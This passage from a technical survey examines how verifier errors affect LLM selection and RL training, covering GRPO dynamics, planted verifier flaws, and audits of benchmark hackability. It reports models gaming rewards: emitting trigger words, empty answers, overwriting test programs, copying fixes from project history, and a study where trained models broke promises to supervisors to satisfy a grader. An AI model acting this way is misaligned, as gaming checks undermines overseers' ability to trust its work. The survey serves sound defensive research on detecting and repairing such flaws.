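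Simple noise can't explain the fall. If a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with equal variance, an output that scores two points higher is one point better on average. Choosing a higher-scoring output would therefore never lower quality on average. Gao and colleagues point out that a decline requires either a different kind of noise or some other fault in the score, such as the misleading perfect 10s above.

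Later work supports some of these findings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train a generator directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted those results too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. The study used GPT-4's preferences as the oracle, so any faults in GPT-4's judgement affect the result.

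Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the gain in true quality is at most

σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2qM)))

where σ is the spread of quality among outputs, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of human comparisons used in training and q is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, stronger selection can't raise this limit. They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and curves of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains.

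Adding comparisons therefore helps slowly, since going from 10,000 to 100,000 raises √(ln M) by only 12%. The KL divergence for best-of-N is about ln N − 1, so the rule also implies that the useful number of draws grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

All these studies measure average quality on a continuous scale and use a model as the oracle. They help explain why heavy selection can backfire, but they don't give the share of submitted outputs that are defective.

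### Planning from a labelled pilot

A team can choose the number of tries and the threshold by running a pilot, in which it generates several outputs for each task in a sample, labels them and records the check's verdicts. Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, uses such a pilot to estimate how solve rates vary between tasks, how often different generators fail on the same tasks and how the check's error rates change with difficulty. It then calculates the expected success of each combination of generator, number of tries, number of verdicts and threshold that fits the budget, and chooses the best.

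Iyengar calibrated SPLIT on half of the tasks in each dataset, usually with 32 outputs per task, and tested it on the rest. In every setting, at least one version of SPLIT came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short of that choice in at least one setting. For example, always using the strongest model fell about 12 points short on MATH, because small budgets didn't cover even one of its outputs.

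SPLIT is less reliable at predicting success rates than at choosing between options. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, its largest prediction error averaged 3 to 9 points depending on the budget, but its choices lost about 1 point or less. Most errors affected all the options alike, so they didn't change the ranking. Predictions for best-of-N were especially fragile. On SWE-bench Verified, replacing the measured upper tail of the judge's scores with a normal distribution turned a 5-point overestimate into a 7-point underestimate.

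The best threshold depends on how many tries the system gets. When a coding agent had one try at each SWE-bench Verified issue, rejecting patches that scored below 0.5 cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some rejected patches were correct and the agent had no second try to replace them. SPLIT used no check for one try, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

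A team that considers submitting a defective patch worse than submitting nothing shouldn't copy those settings, because Iyengar's measure of success counts the two as equally bad. Such a team may need a strict gate even for an agent with a single try. It can still use the pilot's estimates, but it should subtract a penalty for each defective submission before comparing the options.

The pilot may also show that the check is too weak for retries to be worthwhile. On a task with a 20% solve rate, if a check accepts every correct program and rejects 75% of wrong ones, retries can raise the share of correct submissions to at most 50%. Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Self-Play*, tested an alternative in which the model writes practice problems related to the task, trains on them and then tries the task again. On hard programming problems, this method beat retrying at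 every strength of check they tried, and its lead grew as the check got weaker. With no check, it raised the share of correct submissions by 35 percentage points. It didn't help when the original model almost never found a correct solution.

### Moving to a stronger generator

A pilot measures a verifier on one generator's outputs, and the results can be badly wrong for the next generator. In *Variation in Verification*, Qwen2.5-72B judged answers to mathematics problems without seeing the reference answers. It accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once, so harder problems are less likely to explain the whole difference.

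The researchers also had a language model check the answers for surface-level errors, such as self-contradiction. These errors became rarer as the generators got stronger, which fits the first section's explanation that strong models' reasoning is more coherent even when they make mistakes.

A better generator can still reduce the number of defects that reach users, but by less than its accuracy suggests. Suppose a team replaces a generator that is correct 50% of the time with one that is correct 80% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers from both. If the false-accept rate rises from 32% with the old generator to 83% with the new one, the outgoing defect rate falls from 26% to 19%. If the false-accept rate had stayed at 32%, the outgoing defect rate would have fallen to 8%.

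This also explains why a check can narrow the gap between two generators. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering answers with GPT-4o cut Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. A larger judge did little to help with strong generators. GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B each raised the accuracy of those generators' answers by at most about 10 points.

Test suites also tend to accept a larger share of wrong programs when the generator is stronger. Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the ranking by false-accept rate almost exactly matched the ranking by accuracy.

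Stroebl and colleagues report more "false positives" from weaker models on the same benchmark, but they mostly use the term for the outgoing defect rate, the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose Vicuna and GPT-4o each write 1,000 programs, Vicuna solves 10% of tasks and GPT-4o 87%, and the tests accept every correct program. About 14 of Vicuna's 900 wrong programs pass along with its 100 correct ones, so 12% of its passing programs are wrong. About 40 of GPT-4o's 130 wrong programs pass along with its 870 correct ones, so 4% of its passing programs are wrong. GPT-4o has a much higher false-accept rate but a lower outgoing defect rate.

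Gao and colleagues found that generator size had little effect on overoptimisation. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. But they compared only two sizes and measured average scores, so the result is weak evidence of how many wrong answers pass a fixed threshold.

For scored checks, at least part of the rise may come from leaving the threshold unchanged. Suppose the judge from the first section scores every patch from a new generator two points higher than before, correct or not. The old threshold of 7 then works as a threshold of 5 used to, and the false-accept rate rises from 8% to 20%. Raising the threshold to 9 restores the original error rates, because the judge separates correct patches from incorrect ones as well as it did before.

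Iyengar tested this explanation with 19 reward models and answers to MATH-500 problems from two Llama 3.1 models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 reward models accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, about the number expected by chance.

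The test covered only two generators from one family, so the result may not hold for a larger jump in ability. The judges in *Variation in Verification* gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so it is impossible to tell how much of their decline a new threshold would have fixed. A test suite has no threshold to adjust, so a team that moves to a stronger generator may have to write new tests. With a scored judge, the team can label some of the new generator's outputs, reset the threshold using the correct ones, and then measure how many defective ones still pass.

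## Training a generator against the check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), random verifier errors mostly slow learning, but false accepts that the generator can learn to exploit can stop or reverse progress.

### How a verdict changes the generator

Many RLVR systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which repeats four steps.

1. The generator writes a group of responses to one prompt, for example eight.
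2. The verifier gives each response a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the generator's weights so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

If the verifier accepts two of eight responses, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each accepted response gets an advantage of 1.73, and each rejected one gets −0.58. A defective response that the verifier accepts gets the same 1.73 as a correct one. If the verifier accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from that prompt.

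### Random errors

Random errors depend only on whether a response is correct. The average reward of correct responses then exceeds that of defective ones by J = 1 − f − r, as shown in the first section. After the division in step 3, the gap in average advantage is J/σ, where σ = √(q(1 − q)) and q is the share of responses that the verifier accepts.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use this gap to predict how training changes d, the defective share of responses to a prompt. In their simplest model, with one kind of correct response and one kind of defective response,

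change in d per step = −η × (J/σ) × d²(1 − d)²

The learning rate η sets how far each step moves the weights. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether d rises or falls. If J is above zero, d falls towards zero, and a noisier verifier only slows the fall. With a J of 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier. If J is zero, training has no consistent direction. If J is below zero, defective responses become more common until almost all responses are defective. A generator that never produces a correct response can't improve with any verifier, because training has no correct responses to reinforce.

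Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. They used test suites as the oracle and randomly reversed some of the verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems. The table gives averages over five runs.

| J | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
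| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Learning went in the predicted direction. The noisy runs were still behind the clean ones when training ended after 1,410 steps, so the results don't show that noisy training eventually catches up.

With J at 0.3, false accepts did more damage than false rejects. Rad and colleagues link this to their formulas for late training, but those formulas imply that false rejects should do more damage. They predict that after t steps the remaining defects shrink as 1/t² if the verifier never rejects correct responses, but only as 1/t if it sometimes does.

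The division by σ is a better explanation. At the start, about 87% of responses were wrong. The verifier with only false accepts would pass about 74% of responses, while the one with only false rejects would pass about 4%. Accepted responses are rarer in the second case, so σ is smaller and J/σ is about 1.6 instead of 0.7. With eight responses per group, the difference is smaller because many groups contain no accepted response.

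Random errors can also do lasting harm when developers add a penalty for KL divergence from the original model, as many do. Rad and colleagues show that d then settles at a level that depends on J, so more training steps won't remove the loss. The theory also doesn't account for differences between models. Gupta and Joshi report that when Lv, Xie and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, although J was still 0.4.

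### Errors that a generator can learn to trigger

Real verifiers rarely err at random. For example, a test suite with a gap accepts the same wrong program every time. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such systematic errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can check exactly. They introduced one kind of error into the verifier at a time and trained two models against it for 500 steps. The table shows how often a single attempt was correct after training.

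| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

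When the verifier accepted near misses, its false-accept rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every response then earned a reward, so the advantages were zero and accuracy stopped improving.

The generators did more than add the trigger word to their usual responses. When the trigger was "Certainly", they opened with it and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. When it was "python", they wrote Python-like code, which they couldn't run, and made up its output.

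The collapse doesn't fit the formula for random errors. A verifier that accepts every correct answer has a false-reject rate of zero, so J is 1 − f and can't be negative. Under the formula, training could therefore stall but not reverse. However, the formula only separates correct responses from defective ones, and training also changes habits that many responses share. At the start, Qwen's responses were correct about a fifth of the time, but any response containing "python" earned a reward. Training therefore favoured the Python-like style, and Qwen lost the ability to do the sums along with its older style.

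False rejects did much less harm because the generators learned to avoid them. In one test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, so its false-reject rate started near 1 and its J near zero. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repeated words that confused the language detector. Both then improved, though later than with a clean verifier.

### Why the initial error rate did not predict the result

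Egashira and colleagues repeated the trigger experiment with 51 three-word phrases. For each phrase, they calculated the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that responses containing the phrase would get from a perfect verifier. It is positive if those responses are correct more often than others. Four of the phrases show the pattern.

| Phrase | Responses containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
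|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The first two phrases were about equally common, so the verifier started with similar false-accept rates for both. But "to the result" usually appears in correct working, while "reason step by" comes from the instructions, so rewarding "reason step by" taught the generator to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" also had a negative conditional advantage, but it was so rare that it disappeared before doing any harm.

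Training against a verifier with a lower false-accept rate can produce a less accurate generator. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer accepted fewer wrong answers at first than one that accepted them on both sides. But the generator trained against it ended up less accurate, especially for OLMo, probably because the reward pushed answers consistently too high or too low.

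The same flaw can also ruin one generator's training without harming another's. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so its results matched those with a clean verifier. A flaw that works only some of the time is harder to exploit. When "python" triggered acceptance 50% of the time, training was only slightly slower than normal.

These experiments used simple sums and planted flaws, so they can't show how often real verifiers cause a collapse. But they show that a verifier's initial error rates alone aren't enough for a team to certify it for use in training.

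### Judges and rubrics in training

LLM judges have flaws that a generator can exploit on almost any prompt. Gupta and Joshi describe ten runs by Li, Wu and Liu in which a generator trained on mathematics problems against a yes-or-no judge. Five collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly because the generator settled on empty answers, which the judge accepted. The other five used the same kind of judge and didn't collapse, so one successful run is weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

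Problems can also appear late in training. When Huang and colleagues trained a generator against a judge fine-tuned for checking answers, the judge's rewards did not diverge from true accuracy until around step 450.

Rubric judges fail more gradually. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge. Every 25 steps, three stronger models rechecked the criteria that the judge had newly credited. A credit counted as wrong only if all three rejected it. During training, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions.

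These figures are shares of credited criteria, like an outgoing defect rate, so they can rise as training leaves fewer genuine improvements to credit, even if the judge's false-accept rate stays the same. But the generator's HealthBench score also fell after peaking at step 200, losing a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the weak judge's rewards kept rising.

With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the wrong share stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend. Both judges mistakenly credited a criterion when the response met only part of it, only implied the required content, or was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes.

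Other rubric judges reward empty claims. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "vacuous credit", where a judge gives a high score for reassurances or generic safety advice even though the required content is missing. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found high scores for responses that merely claimed to be correct. For one of its trained models, all eight responses earned full credit on 41.2% of prompts, so the rubric could no longer separate better responses from worse ones.

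### Training against leaky unit tests

Natural gaps in unit tests did far less damage in a controlled experiment. In the audit, Rajan had called for comparing training on weak tests with training on repaired ones. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran this comparison on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and specified the main analysis before collecting the data. One group of runs used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about 100 generated tests per task. Everything else was the same, including the 250 training tasks and the starting model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B.

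After 400 steps, the model trained on the original tests had earned 8.37 percentage points more training reward than the comparison model. On held-out tasks, scored with the generated tests, it was only 0.20 points behind, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 points behind. The share of rewarded programs that failed the generated tests rose only slightly during training, from 14.5% to 15.2%. Of these programs, 47.6% were actually wrong, and the rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the generated tests.

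Zhang found no sign that the model had learned new ways to pass. The untrained model already wrote most of the same wrong outputs. On the task with the most persistent leak, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on one trick. A check of 16 programs per task before training also predicted which tasks would leak. On tasks this check flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false accepts, compared with 2.1% on the others.

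The result offers limited reassurance because accuracy on held-out tasks rose by only about two to three points in either group, which left little improvement for the leaks to reduce. The upper limit on the loss, 0.75 points, is about a third of that improvement. Two other small models gave similar results, but larger models or longer runs might learn exploits that these did not.

### Reconciling the results

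The studies' results are more consistent once we separate verifier errors that reward the same behavior on many prompts from those that don't. An empty answer that fools a judge works on nearly every question, so each reward makes the generator more likely to give one again. A gap in the tests for one task usually rewards a wrong program that is useless on other tasks, and random errors don't consistently reward any behavior.

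The generator must also produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which models could overwrite the program that tested their work. Only two of eight models learned to do this through reinforcement learning alone. Six models first learned from example solutions, 1.2% of which contained this kind of cheating. Two of the six then began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed.

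Finally, the result depends on whether a response can have the habit and still be correct. This is possible for a response that begins with "Certainly" but not for an empty one.

Some errors fall between these cases. Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with a model's own wrong answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong references grew, by 1.5 points at 10% and 9.8 points at 100%. The model couldn't trigger these errors with one trick, but each wrong reference still reinforced a mistake it was already likely to make.

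A rise in benchmark scores doesn't prove that the verifier was good. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards have a J of zero, so in theory they should produce no improvement. Researchers still disagree about the cause. The model may have seen the test problems before, or the algorithm may amplify behaviors that already work. Llama models gained little or got worse, so results from a single model family can mislead.

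### Models that act on what they believe the grader wants

Besides specific tricks, a generator may learn "reward-seeking", a general tendency to follow whatever it believes its grader rewards. Normal behaviour can't reveal this tendency when the grader rewards what the developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a July 2026 study by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore made the grader's rewards conflict with the developer's wishes.

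Two copies of the same model were trained on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task finished. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If a model's behaviour depends on the grader's preferences, the copies should behave differently.

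The researchers tested checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Late in the run, the copy trained to believe that the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. Earlier in the run, the figures were 40% and 24%. The shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports the same pattern on a second test involving falsifying regulatory reports.

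Such a model might exploit a check it had never trained against if it could work out what the check accepts. Keeping the final gate separate from the training verifier would then give less protection. The study measured choices between conflicting preferences, though, not how often defective outputs passed a gate.

The effect may not appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR.

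### Remedies and their limits

If the error rates are known and the errors are random, the algorithm can correct for them by replacing each reward with

(reward − f) / J

The corrected reward applies the Rogan-Gladen correction to single outputs, and it averages 1 for correct responses and 0 for defective ones. GRPO's third step would cancel this correction, because subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation removes any shift or change of scale. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore apply their correction after that step. A low J makes the corrected rewards erratic. For example, with f at 0.4 and J at 0.2, an accepted response gets a reward of 3 and a rejected one gets −2.

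Cai, Wang and colleagues use a version that needs only the false-reject rate. They estimate this rate during training by sending about 10% of the matcher's rejections to a small model.

A second verifier can also restore rewards that the first one wrongly withheld. TinyV, a small model from Xu and colleagues, checks only answers that a matcher has rejected. A team can also use the oracle as the verifier on some steps, or make a judge harder to fool by training it on the tricks that a generator has found. The oracle results in the table come from Egashira and colleagues, and the rest come from Gupta and Joshi's compilation.

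| Remedy | Error it was tested on | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues' correction | Planted false rejects that depend on format | Score of 31.2 instead of 20.4 |
| Cai and colleagues' correction | Errors of real verifiers | Gain of 1.2 to 2.8 points |
| El Mansouri and colleagues' correction | Errors of real reward models | Gain of up to 6.7 points in mathematics |
| TinyV | A matcher's false rejects | Gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points for 6% more time per step |
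| Oracle on one step in ten | Planted false accepts that cause a plateau | Mostly restored normal learning, with a delay |
| Oracle on one step in two | Planted false accepts that cause a collapse | Prevented the collapse |
| Hardened judge | False accepts found during training | Average false accepts per run fell from 655 to 42 |

The corrections are a poor choice against errors that a generator can trigger. If the team measures f at 5% and it then rises to nearly 100% during training, the correction still treats an accepted response as almost certainly correct. Researchers haven't tested either correction on such errors. Cai and colleagues' version also failed when the wrong reference answers matched the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates.

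A second verifier such as TinyV can accept wrong answers that the first rejected, and Xu and colleagues don't report TinyV's false-accept rate. A verifier that is more accurate on a fixed set of answers may not help much in training. The xVerify model classifies answers far more accurately than a common matcher, but it improved the trained generator by only 0.8 points.

Occasional oracle checks protect the generator's accuracy but usually don't stop it from using the trigger. In most of Egashira and colleagues' runs, the cheap verifier's false-accept rate still rose to 1 because the generator learned to combine the trigger with correct work. A team could end up with a good generator and a verifier that can't catch the generator's mistakes.

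Hardening the judge prevented all eight collapses that false accepts had caused across two datasets. But when the researchers searched for new tricks, they found some that still passed the hardened judges 9% to 31% of the time. They also tested only one pairing of generator and judge. For both reasons, hardening is best combined with regular oracle checks.

### What to log during a run

The training reward can't show whether a generator is improving. Suppose 80% of a generator's responses are defective at the start and the verifier's false-accept and false-reject rates are both 10%, so it accepts 26% of responses. In one run, the defective share falls to 40% and the error rates stay the same. In another, the defective share stays at 80% but the false-accept rate rises to 50%. The verifier accepts 58% of responses in both runs. In the first, 7% of the accepted responses are defective, compared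 with 69% in the second.

Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend reporting both error rates on the generator's own outputs at the start and end of training. A team can estimate them with the weighted samples described earlier. Their protocol and the experiments above suggest recording the following.

- **The verifier:** its version, its settings for extracting answers, and how it treats invalid responses. The final evaluation should use a separate grader.
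- **Oracle accuracy beside the training reward:** a growing gap between them is the clearest warning. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge with a stronger judge from another family every 20 steps, on questions outside the training set. If either judge is too generous by a fixed amount, the gap is there from the start but doesn't grow.
- **Groups with identical rewards:** a rise in groups where every response passes can mean that the generator has mastered the task or found a trigger. Labelling some of the accepted responses shows which.
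- **Changes in the outputs:** the share of empty or very short responses, and phrases that have suddenly become common among accepted ones.
- **Several runs:** different random seeds, more than one model family, and a comparison run with random rewards.

How often to check for exploitation depends on how fast a generator can find a flaw in the verifier. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that generators began exploiting six of eight planted judge biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Checking every 20 steps would catch even the fastest of these exploits early, while checking only at the end could waste most of a run.

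Saving checkpoints also helps, because the best one may come well before the last. If frequent oracle checks cost too much, Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper signal for rubric training. They have the generator write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely it would be to write the same responses without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this difference reached its minimum within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger judges' scores. The training judge's own scores peaked at or near the end of every run, so a team relying on them would have had no reason to stop earlier.

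## Testing a check with deliberately wrong outputs and repairing it

A false-accept rate measured on ordinary outputs is an average over the mistakes a generator usually makes. Suppose a check accepts 1% of ordinary defective patches, and one defective patch in 1,000 has a feature that always makes the check accept it. A team that labels 300 defective patches has a 74% chance of never seeing that feature, but a generator that has learned to produce it will pass the check every time.

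Generators differ widely in how often they exploit such gaps. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) audited passing attempts on SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer coding tasks. The share of passed tasks on which at least one passing attempt had gamed the evaluation was 24% for Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for Claude Fable 5 and 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. The comparison is rough because the models ran under different settings. These figures also aren't defect rates, because many of the attempts had found the reference solution in the project's history, and a copied solution can be correct.

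To find out which wrong outputs a check would accept from a generator trying to exploit it, a team first has to test the check with wrong outputs designed to pass.

### Searching for wrong solutions that pass

The procedure has four steps.

1. An attacker, usually a language model, writes solutions meant to pass the check without solving the task.
2. The team runs the check on each one.
3. The team compares every passing solution with the reference, first as text and then by running both on the same inputs, and discards those that behave identically.
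4. A task counts as hackable if at least one wrong solution remains.

Rajan applied this procedure to 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The attacker saw the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, and proposed up to three patches per task. For the comparison, another model wrote scripts like those in the earlier audit of training data. Each script ran twice on the reference solution so that inputs whose results varied between runs could be dropped.

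| Attacker | Tasks passed with any patch | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input the bug report describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.6% | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.3% | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, reference hidden | 49.0% | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The Sonnet 5.5 figures are averages of three runs. Without step 3, the hackability rate for Sonnet 4 would have been 28.6%, because on three of its 14 tasks the only patches that passed were the correct fix.

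An attacker model is more likely to return the reference fix by mistake when it can't see the reference. The reference fix made up 31% of Sonnet 5.5's passing patches when it couldn't see the reference, compared with 4% when it could. If a bug needs only a small fix, the shortest patch that passes the tests may be the right one. The model may also have memorised some of the fixes.

As in the audit of training data, some patches that differ from the reference may be valid fixes, so the last column gives a stricter rate.

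### What a hackability rate measures

A hackability rate is a share of tasks, not of outputs. Sonnet 4 submitted 127 patches, seven of which behaved like the reference. If every patch that failed the tests was wrong, the tests accepted 18 of 120 wrong patches (15%), even though 22.4% of the tasks were hackable. One accepted wrong patch makes a task hackable, so more attempts can raise the rate but not lower it. Over its three runs, Sonnet 5.5 hacked 35 of the 49 tasks (71%) at least once.

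The hackability rate also depends on both the check and the attacker. With the same tests, the stronger model hacked more than twice as many tasks as the weaker one. Reports of a hackability rate should therefore specify the attacker, the number of attempts and what the attacker could see. All 49 tasks came from two Python projects, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

The reported share of hackable tasks also depends on the counting rules. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) had three models attack five sets of command-line tasks without seeing the checks. They report 3,632 successful attacks and count 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%) as hackable. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, reports the same number of successful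 attacks but counts 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%) as hackable. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, the first paper gives 15% and the second gives 53%.

A check that an attacker can often hack may still accept few wrong solutions from ordinary generators. On DeepSWE, Rajan's attacker hacked 8% of tasks, but the strict review described earlier found that only 0.9% of the leading models' passing patches were wrong. Such a check may be good enough to filter ordinary outputs but still risky to train against.

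Benchmark scores can't confirm an audit either. Models on the SWE-bench leaderboard had a pass rate 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had hacked than on other tasks of similar difficulty. The gap was almost as large, 27.1 points, for all the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had passed with any patch, right or wrong. Most of the difference therefore reflects how easy the tasks are to pass, and it doesn't prove that weak tests inflate scores.

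### Repaired and newer benchmarks

Rajan also had Sonnet 5.5 attack four benchmarks released in 2026. It usually made two attempts per task, one without access to the tests and one with access. An attack counted only if it failed a new test or corrected grader that the reference solution passed.

| Benchmark | Tasks attacked | Tasks hacked |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | 100 | 23 (23%) |
| DeepSWE | 112 | 9 (8.0%) |
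| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 62 | 2 (3.2%) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 67 | 1 (1.5%) |

These rates aren't comparable with the 57.8% above, because the attacker had fewer attempts and the counting rule was stricter. On SWE-bench Pro V2, another 35 tasks had a passing patch that the audit could not classify.

The 23% is striking because SWE-bench Pro V2 came out of a large clean-up. Dan, Da and colleagues report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) that 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing problems that automated audits had flagged in the original 731 tasks. The project repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89.

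Most of that work dealt with false rejects. In 403 of the 480 affected tasks, the main defect was one that makes correct solutions fail, such as a test for something that wasn't in the instructions. Only 34 tasks were listed as having insufficient tests. The engineers did not write new tests, so they discarded 33 of these and added one assertion to the other. Every remaining task accepts the reference and rejects an empty patch, but a check can do both and still accept many wrong solutions.

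The clean-up did close off other ways to cheat. Agents can now reach only their own model over the network, and the project's history no longer contains the fix. The grader now applies each patch to a fresh copy of the project and runs the tests there, instead of where the agent worked. Some agents that couldn't download a dependency had made a fake one outside their patch, so their work passed in the old setting but failed in the fresh copy.

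Terminal-Bench-Science was the hardest to hack. Rajan also gave an agent up to an hour per task to study the grader's likely behaviour and try several approaches, and it passed none of the 61 tasks it finished. If those tasks were a random sample, we could be 95% confident that this agent could hack less than about 5% of tasks.

One likely reason is that these graders compare a scientific result, such as a fitted parameter or a reconstructed map, with a known answer. A wrong result usually fails that comparison, whereas an incorrect program can pass a test suite by handling only the tested inputs. Wrong results can still pass graders that allow too much error or ignore part of the result, but attacks are a poor way to find those graders.

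### Planting known faults

Mutation testing can find gaps in a program's tests without an attacker. A tool makes small changes to a correct program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and runs the tests on each changed version, called a mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail. Some changes don't affect what the program does, so no test can catch them. If the tests miss 30 of 200 mutants, and 10 of those 30 behave exactly like the original, the tests have accepted 20 of 190 faulty programs, which is a false-accept rate of 10.5% for planted faults only.

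How well planted faults represent real ones depends on who wrote the code. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues studied 1,502 high-priority bugs at Google. For about 70% of them, the test added with the bug fix caught a planted fault that the earlier tests had missed. A developer who had seen that planted fault and written a test for it might have prevented the real bug.

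Petrović and colleagues examined 50 of the remaining bugs. A wider range of planted faults could have helped with 27 of them. The other 23 had no obvious planted equivalent, for example because the program followed the wrong specification. Mutation testing can show whether tests would detect a badly implemented algorithm, but not whether it was the right algorithm.

The link looks weaker for code written by language models. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,066 faulty programs from five models. A model wrote tests for them, and the researchers selected smaller suites that kept the full set's mutation score. These suites included an input that exposed the fault only 32% of the time, no better than suites selected by line coverage (33%).

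Only 1% to 2% of the faults made a test fail. The tests often ran the faulty code on an input that triggered the fault but expected the wrong result, probably because the model had based the expected result on that code. A team that asks a model for tests should have it work out the expected results from the instructions, though this helped only modestly in the study. The figures would be higher for typical mistakes, because Hamidi and colleagues kept only faults that fewer than a quarter of their tests had exposed.

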